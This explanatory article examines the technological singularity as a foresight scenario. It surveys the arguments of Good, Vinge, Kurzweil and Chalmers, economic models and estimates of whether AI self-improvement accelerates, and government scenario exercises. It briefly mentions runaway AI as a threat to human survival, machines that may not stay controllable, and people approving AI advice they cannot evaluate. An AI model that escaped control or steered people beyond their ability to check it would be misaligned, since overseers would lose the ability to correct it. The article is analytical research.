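# The technological singularity as a foresight scenario: what it claims and how its forecasts have fared

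## What the singularity scenario claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for present models to describe. Most writers who take it seriously envision an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones, at a rising pace. The idea dates to the 1950s and 1960s. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the name, which has never had a single agreed meaning. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, but he also described the transition as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. His description fits Kurzweil's use of the word but is harder to reconcile with the older idea of a runaway intelligence explosion.

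### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay by the mathematician's friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). In a single sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not date the conversation or present the words as von Neumann's own, though later authors often quote them as his. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so that it has no limit there, not even an infinite one. It is now impossible to tell whether either man meant the technical sense.

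The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, which came into the scenario with the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined researchers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more money, a baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, which he defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

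Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument more tightly. The paragraph that everyone quotes from it comes to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
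4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. If someone builds the first ultraintelligent machine, then, people need never invent anything else.

Good attached a proviso to the last step, that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Step 4 has a gap, because being better than people at design does not obviously mean being able to design something better than oneself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in his reconstruction of the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). On his account, the machine can design something better than the best machine people can design, and people designed the machine itself, so it can design something better than itself. Good's definition secures that first step, but it does not guarantee that later steps will be as large. That requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality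 thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption and the best one to attack. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation is followed by 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers replies that the thesis need only hold for one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence, which he takes to mean at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

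Good had already considered the first of these possibilities in the 1962 essay, where he accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, people would have to settle for machines that are "merely fantastically useful". These would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the music and poetry would be uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought there was probably no ceiling, but gave no conclusive argument.

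### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer who advocated Good's view, sorted the uses of "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One is Good's intelligence explosion. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

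Vinge (1993) made a claim about prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calling the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would, he argued, leave people roughly as far behind as people left the animals. He named four routes to such minds: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Good had touched on the same difficulty of prediction when he wrote of the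 machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

It is less clear how much prediction would fail. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of the claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. But a spectator who cannot guess its moves can still guess who will win. Vinge also made a fair number of guesses about the world after the singularity, including that minds would copy and merge parts of themselves. His claim that prediction fails is easier to defend if it applies only to details.

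In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in a technology makes the next one easier, so that capability grows exponentially and people eventually merge with their machines. He reads the von Neumann remark as an observation about exponential growth, an interpretation that goes well beyond Ulam's sentence.

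Exponential growth has no singular point. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date, and any stretch of its curve looks like any other after a change of scale. The position of the "knee of the curve", which Kurzweil placed near the present in 2005, therefore depends on the scale of the axes. Kurzweil acknowledged that year that growth rates would stay finite while looking "essentially vertical". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift with their present level of intelligence. He adds that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, which is nearly the opposite of what Vinge expected.

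A true singular point requires the doubling times themselves to shrink. Chalmers quotes an early version of this argument from Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work and the workers are AI systems running on the computers being sped up. The first doubling after human equivalence takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four calendar years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Physical limits would stop the process before speed became infinite.

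Yudkowsky concluded that the modest versions of the three schools support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, describing the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both Vinge's view that such a description is impossible and Good's view that progress would by then have outpaced the trend.

Even in their modest versions, each of these claims can be true without the others. If AI systems took over enough of AI research to double its pace, machines would be speeding up their own development, but researchers would not have to discard their models as long as they could still plot and extend the curve of progress. A single superhuman mind that could not build a better one would bring about much of what Vinge described without an intelligence explosion. In computing, Kurzweil's claim has held without the others. By his figures,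 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005, and human engineers were still designing the hardware throughout that period.

### What the scenario needs before anyone can test it

An advocate of the singularity scenario has to specify what the machine can do at the start, how its work feeds into the next machine, how fast this happens, and what changes outside computing as a result. Without these details, the claim that machines will improve themselves and everything will change is too vague to be proved wrong.

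Good set the starting capability very high, at superiority in all intellectual activities, but Chalmers points out that a system well below human level overall could start the loop if it could improve itself or design better systems. He also restates the argument without the notion of general intelligence, which many researchers distrust. This version requires some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write still better programmers.

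The loop in which AI systems help build their more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because developers only have to train a new model, while the chip-production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. An explosion might run on software alone or might need two or all three loops, so its speed is unclear unless a claim specifies which loops are involved.

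The debate about takeoff concerns how quickly AI would progress from roughly human-level to far superhuman. A faster takeoff would leave less time to react. Estimates vary widely. Vinge wondered about the state of the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, while Chalmers allowed decades for each step and thought years not unreasonable. *What are the differences between a singularity …*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out why takeoff speed and recursive self-improvement are separate questions. Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump driven by one system improving itself, but later came to think that ordinary improvement by human researchers might produce a large enough leap before self-improvement began. The economist Robin Hanson also expected very fast change eventually, but through a more gradual process spread across many actors. A slow takeoff could still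 be dramatic. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, predicts one and considers an intelligence explosion "very likely".

Advocates most often take for granted the scenario's effect on the outside world, but Chalmers is careful about it. He argues that people care about an explosion because they care about particular abilities, such as doing science, making weapons or being happy, and that most of these do not amplify themselves. They will grow only to the extent that they rise with the ability that does, which he finds more plausible for science than for happiness. In a note to Good's 1962 essay, an editor similarly suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Programming ability could therefore explode while medicine or manufacturing changed only modestly.

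### Scenario and forecast

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. People who work in foresight, the organised study of several possible futures, use scenarios to inform present decisions without claiming that any of them will come true. A forecast states what will happen, by when or with what probability, so people can score it afterwards. Writers on the singularity often mix the two. In the 1965 paper that contains his argument, Good also gives better-than-even odds that an ultraintelligent machine will be built within the twentieth century.

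Chalmers separated the scenario from its dates. He argues that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI "before long", greater-than-human AI "soon after" and superintelligence soon after that. He says the precise values of these phrases are not too important, and lets "before long" mean centuries and "soon after" mean decades. Setting a date requires extra premises. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, traces Kurzweil's 2045 date largely to an extrapolation of hardware trends and a guess about how much machine computation would produce a large disruption. If 2045 passes without a singularity, the forecast will be wrong, but the scenario may still be right, because the error may be in the guess or the hardware trend. Likewise, the end of the twentieth century counted against Good's odds, although one miss cannot refute odds only slightly better than even, and it did not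 affect the proportionality thesis.

This makes the scenario hard to refute, which is a weakness as well as a strength. If any obstacle could excuse a failure, the scenario would be untestable. Chalmers therefore restricts "defeaters" to things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. If systems use that capacity freely and progress still stalls, the argument has failed. Missed dates also matter when there are many of them. Chalmers concedes that AI has a long history of optimistic predictions, many of them not obviously unreasonable when people made them, and that their failure should change prior beliefs significantly.

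Vinge went further than most by describing what we would see if no singularity were coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Kurzweil's price-performance figures show no such levelling by 2023. That removes one reason for doubt, but it is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, since human engineers with good design tools can also keep hardware improving.

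### What can be checked now

Researchers can test whether an AI system writes code or runs experiments as well as a given group of people, but there is no agreed test for Good's "all the intellectual activities." Economists can already look for effects on output and employment, whether or not AI systems are improving themselves. Researchers can also measure how fast capabilities grow, though a trend measured up to human level does not show what happens beyond it.

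The self-improvement loop can be partly examined in existing systems. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review attempts to make language models, the systems behind chatbots, improve themselves. They distinguish weak self-improvement, where a system gets better within a fixed framework and returns diminish, from strong self-improvement, where it gets better at improving. They class virtually all current systems as weak and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. In Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, still depends on outside benchmarks and criteria set by people.

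The preprint is good evidence that present systems do not sustain the loop alone, but weaker evidence about loops that include people. Its criterion is autonomous improvement, and its examples are mostly published research prototypes. AI could still speed up the building of its successors while human researchers choose the goals and check the results. AI companies can measure internally whether that is happening, and by how much.

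The proportionality thesis cannot yet be tested above the human level. Testing it would require several generations of machines, each better than people at designing machines and each designing the next, so that someone could compare the size of the improvements between generations. Vinge's limit on prediction is even harder to test in advance. The only test is to write down detailed predictions before the event and compare them with what happens.

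## Theory: when self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Good's argument depends on how much better each machine is at designing the next one. Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis with general reasoning, but economists who model AI research have since split it into two quantities they can try to measure: how much faster software improves when research effort rises, and how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find. If the first effect outweighs the second, AI systems that do their own research will improve at a rising rate. Otherwise, they will at best improve at a steady rate and will probably slow down. Most published estimates put the two effects too close together to tell from the data which is larger.

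### The growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives technology. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how later authors adapted it to AI. They let A stand for the level of AI software, usually its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Then:

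growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here R is research effort and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that effort is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the rate for the same effort.

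With a fixed staff of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers. AI changes the picture because better software is itself more research labour. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation reduces to:

growth rate of A = g₀ × (A/A₀)^e, where e = λ − β

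A₀ and g₀ are the level and the growth rate at the start. Suppose that g₀ is 0.5 a year, a rate that would make software about 65% better after one year if it held steady. The time to each doubling then depends on e:

| Doubling | e = 0.5 | e = 0 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.17 years | 1.39 years | 1.66 years |
| Second | 0.83 years | 1.39 years | 2.34 years |
| Third | 0.59 years | 1.39 years | 3.31 years |
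| Fourth | 0.41 years | 1.39 years | 4.69 years |

In the first column, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and the curve becomes vertical at year 4. In the last column, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. Software is still 16 times better after 12 years, but by then it is growing at a quarter of its original rate.

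Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β instead of the difference. Along a path of steady growth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling effort makes software four times as efficient, so the same hardware can do four times as much research and progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, doubling effort makes software only 41% more efficient, which is too little to double effort again, so progress fades. If r is 1, growth stays exponential.

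The ratio shows whether growth accelerates, but it does not fix how quickly. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and e is 0.5, as in the first column. Halving both exponents leaves r at 2 but cuts e to 0.25, which moves the vertical asymptote from year 4 to year 8. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Its threshold is also 1, but its values are not comparable with the estimates below.)

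The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked with equations of this kind in 1985, well before economists took up the subject. Ord takes a toy model from him, the same speed explosion that Chalmers later quoted from Yudkowsky, which reaches its asymptote after four years. This model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the growth equation, meaning that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. Neither condition holds in the chip industry, where each doubling has needed more labour and capital than the last.

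All of this assumes that a power law holds at every level of capability. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, considers a case in which the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. After a time T, intelligence has grown in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The post's author, who has a background in computational complexity, finds diminishing returns like those in chess very plausible for machine design, but admits that nobody can know. Ord describes a case in which the absolute rate of improvement is proportional to A log A, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote.

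### Why no real quantity diverges

In the accelerating example, software becomes 100 times better than it was at the start by year 3.6, and 1,600 times better by year 3.9. At year 4 the equation gives infinity. Ord doubts anyone in the field expects that to happen. Modellers take the asymptote as a sign that the equation will stop describing the process before then, much as exponential growth describes a population only until crowding sets in.

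Self-improvement could stop because A reaches a ceiling. A given chip presumably has a best possible algorithm, and there is presumably a best possible chip that people can make from silicon. Training data may lack the information a system needs to learn some skills, and some problems, such as predicting chaotic systems far ahead, may be impossible for any reasoner to solve. Self-improvement could also stall well below all of these limits because of some shortcoming in the AI that began it. A ceiling alone is not much reassurance, since it might be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

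Ord puts more weight on a limit to speed. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and release one model before that model can help with the next. He calls the length of one such round the generation time. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds that halve in length each time meet this condition, but rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on do not. If rounds have any minimum length, a vertical asymptote is impossible, however much each round achieves.

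A round of self-improvement can already take seconds when an AI system rewrites only the software tools around a model, but these gains will soon run out unless the model itself changes. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. In the accelerating example above, the sixth doubling should take about two and a half months. If a developer needs at least three months to train and deploy a model, that generation would have to more than double efficiency to keep progress on the curve, and each later generation would need a larger gain than the last.

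Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would pass through several phases. Progress would start out exponential, at the pace of human research. It would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling. Anyone who measured it during the second phase would see growth rates rising and might predict a singularity. Rising growth rates alone don't imply one, however. A capability measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would still be finite at every date.

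Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a machine stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures on that task becomes infinite, even if the machine can do nothing else. Ord points out that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, which is far short of infinite intelligence.

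### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and dividing that by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes the efficiency of training language models to triple each year. Staff and experimental computing at the leading companies also roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1.

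Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the cost of running trained models, because that determines how much AI labour a company gets from its hardware. Tadepalli compares his result with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
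|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language-model training | About 1 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
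| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |

Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, with a lower end just above 1. Eth and Davidson's range starts at 1, and the other ranges extend both above and below it. Most of the central values favour acceleration, but several of these studies rely on similar data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

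Both growth rates are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year for small-scale training to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort tripled each year, those rates would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. Most studies have to use total headcount to measure research effort, which includes people who do no research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this AI coding as research effort would lower r, unless algorithms had also begun to improve faster.

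A more basic worry is that these numbers may not apply to a software-only explosion, because they come from years when companies were also training with more and more computing power. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale, and they might stop helping if hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they outrun the computing power available for training. In that case, an r measured while hardware was growing would be far too high for a world in which hardware was fixed.

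### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The simple growth equation also includes thinking as the only input to research. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and those experiments use scarce chips. Automation could add a huge amount of thinking without adding any chips. Whether this blocks an explosion depends on how well researchers can make up for fewer experiments, for instance by designing them better or running them at small scale.

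Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case would mean:

- If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for computing, and the condition for an explosion is the familiar one that r exceeds 1.
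- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling set by computing, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion on their own.
- If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r rises to 1 divided by the weight of thinking in research.

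That last case makes the estimates of r look less favourable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the weight of thinking at 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in US data. That would make the threshold about 1.4, which only one central value in the table exceeds. AI companies spend much more heavily on computing than most research organisations do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training models, which would raise the threshold to 3.

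To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They first compared research computing per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. Computing became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58, well within the range where labour and computing can replace each other.

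The second method accounts for the growing size of the best models. If experiments must be nearly as large as a leading model to be informative, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of computing fell. This gives σ = −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

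So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. There is some reason to doubt the first method, because if raw computing were the right input, allowing for model size should not have changed the result, and it changed it enormously. But the second method depends more heavily on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing in every company and every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected, but if it changed over time, both could be badly wrong. The data also cover only human labour, so they don't show how millions of AI researchers would make do with fewer experiments.

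### Automating only part of research

People will also remain a bottleneck as long as AI can do only some research tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli builds a similar structure into the growth model, defining "capability" as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do and "efficiency" as how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing.

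An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work ever faster, but progress is still limited by the work people have to do. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour, running on the same hardware, over more tasks.

The efficiency condition is again r, at 1.07. For the capability condition, Tadepalli uses the growth of time horizons and the spread of task lengths in the tests used to measure them. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. His central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and anything above 1 meets the condition. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, though the capability estimate is too high if real research is messier than the 96 timed tasks behind it.

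When Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He says this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which is the subject of Whitfill and Wu's paper. He found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs together.

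### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI would have to help researchers today for progress to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks from the research institute Epoch AI. Judging from past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for progress to sustain itself, so each point would have to increase it by roughly 15%.

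They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff have since reported in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The loop would have needed a gain of nearly twelvefold over the same period.

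The real shortfall is probably larger. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it comes from people's own impressions of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. If AI researchers gained the same amount, each point would add only 2% to 4%, and the loop would be 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

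However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. The paper predicts that each point will be worth more than the last, because a system that can almost do a researcher's job is much more useful than one that can complete a line of code. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The finding suggests that the loop had not become self-sustaining during the period studied, but it is weak evidence about how long that will last.

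The loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that procedure's computing to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other procedure. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think them likely, because AI is better at improving things that are easy to check. For the same reason, AI might become much better at optimising algorithms while its value to the rest of the economy rose slowly.

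### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers have disputed the same points without using these estimates. In 2010, Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was not vastly more intelligent on the scale of possible minds, but he designed a computer, and the average person designs nothing comparable. A 10% gain in intelligence might therefore lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

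David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, thinks a difference between two people is far too little evidence that returns will stay high over many generations of machines. He expects returns to fall because ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds up the rest, and physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear gains in performance, as in chess.

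The fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out accelerating progress, because in the growth equation each improvement also adds to the research labour looking for the next one. The evidence from chess is ambiguous. Ord notes that the standard chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore improving exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it is unclear which description is better.

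Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and duration are harder to answer. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments could stop an explosion at almost any plausible value of r. Every estimate of r comes from a limited period of progress in which people did most of the research. Nobody has shown that returns would stay high even for as long as Chalmers's argument requires, and the models assume that r is constant.

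### One project or a whole economy

Self-improvement could accelerate inside a single project or across many companies and industries. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008, with Yudkowsky arguing for a local explosion, in which one system pulls far ahead of everyone else. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the premise is that a "seed AI" slightly better than people at general problem-solving starts to design better AIs. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written after the debate, analyzes the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

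Hanson replied that innovation rarely works this way. He sees a capable mind as a large collection of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, most of which any one project would have to get from outside. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, but their first adopters did not take over the world, because others copied or traded with them. He expected the same of AI.

Yudkowsky answered that those earlier innovators could not redesign their own brains. An AI system could apply an improvement to itself and use the result to find another, without selling anything or waiting for customers. He took human evolution as evidence that a modest change in brain design can have enormous consequences. Hanson's argument is stronger if progress requires many small improvements from many sources, and Yudkowsky's is stronger if a few insights account for most of it.

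Formal models now cover both possibilities. Davidson's 2023 framework was an early formal model of takeoff. His 2025 paper with Eth concentrates on software and assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add other fields of research and the extra research funding that higher output provides. In their model, growth becomes explosive if all these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is a large assumption, however, and the result also depends on automation advancing fast enough to keep bottlenecks from limiting growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about whole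 economies in which AI can substitute for workers.

A local explosion of the kind Yudkowsky described would have to run mostly on the hardware one project already had, so it would need a high r and a way around the shortage of experiments. An economy-wide explosion could happen with weaker returns to software, because rising output would pay for more chips and data. But people or machines would have to build the factories and power stations, and Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger loops to be slower.

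## Scenario exercises: the singularity as one future among several

Theory leaves open whether AI systems that do their own research would improve ever faster or gradually stall, so governments have to plan for both. Some use scenario exercises, in which a group describes a few contrasting futures and checks how its policies would fare in each. The main recent exercises on AI include a take-off alongside futures where progress slows or stops. They are useful for finding weak points in a plan but much less useful for judging whether a take-off will happen, because the people who made them chose futures for variety and usefulness and mostly declined to say how likely each one is.

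### How a scenario exercise is made

Kyosovska and Crichton Miller (2026) call foresight "exploratory rather than predictive". As they describe it, participants usually identify the main drivers of change, combine them into several plausible futures, and then work backwards from the outcomes they want to the policies that could produce them, a step called backcasting. The think tank CEPS followed this method with 21 experts and stakeholders to explore how AI might affect innovation and jobs in Europe by 2045.

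Combining the drivers quickly produces too many futures to use. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office narrowed them down for its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Staff began with five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that were inconsistent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, rather than most likely, and the office wrote each of these up as a story.

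Once the scenarios are written, officials can test a policy against each one by asking who would benefit, what would stop the policy working and what they should change now. They can also add a sudden shock to see whether the policy would still work.

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviews the ways people have explored the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys, and finds none that predicts it reliably. Avin still sees value in these methods because they widen the range of futures people have considered and give people a common language for discussing which ones to aim for. Avin also warns of what the biologist Drew Endy called "the half pipe of doom", in which attention concentrates on utopian and dystopian extremes, with very little given to the futures between them.

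### Planning for a future nobody can describe

The singularity is hard to explore through scenario exercises. If Vinge was right that present models fail there, a detailed story about life afterwards is guesswork. Planners usually handle this problem in three ways.

Scenario planners can treat the singularity as a wild card, a shock that could interrupt any of the other futures and that they don't try to narrate. *Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021, comes close to this. None of its five scenarios depends on machines that improve themselves, but it includes "runaway AI" in a short list of threats to human survival, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Treating the singularity this way avoids claiming knowledge that nobody has, but it also leaves out the years before the event, when a government could still act.

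Planners can instead describe only the lead-up to a singularity. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the main narrative ends in 2030. The office adds a few points about 2040 but warns that outcomes become significantly more uncertain over that period.

The third approach is to make the singularity a full branch and carry the story past it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, follows superintelligent systems to 2032 and, in one ending, to 2196. It gets round Vinge's problem mainly by describing what people would see, such as factories making "seemingly alien goods" and leaders approving advice they can't evaluate, while leaving the machines' own purposes vague. That is sensible if the broad outcome is easier to foresee than the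 details. But nobody could have good grounds for some of the figures, such as a human population of 220 million in 2196.

### Five futures from nine questions

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. The team says it started with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions, although its published lists name only 22. It kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question:

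- Can AI agents reliably plan and carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs?
- Can AI speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold?
- Are safeguards good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people?
- Does anyone know how to make AI systems share their developer's goals once people can no longer judge the systems' work accurately?
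- Is the leading US developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can the public download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations?
- Have the US and China both launched huge state-backed projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models?

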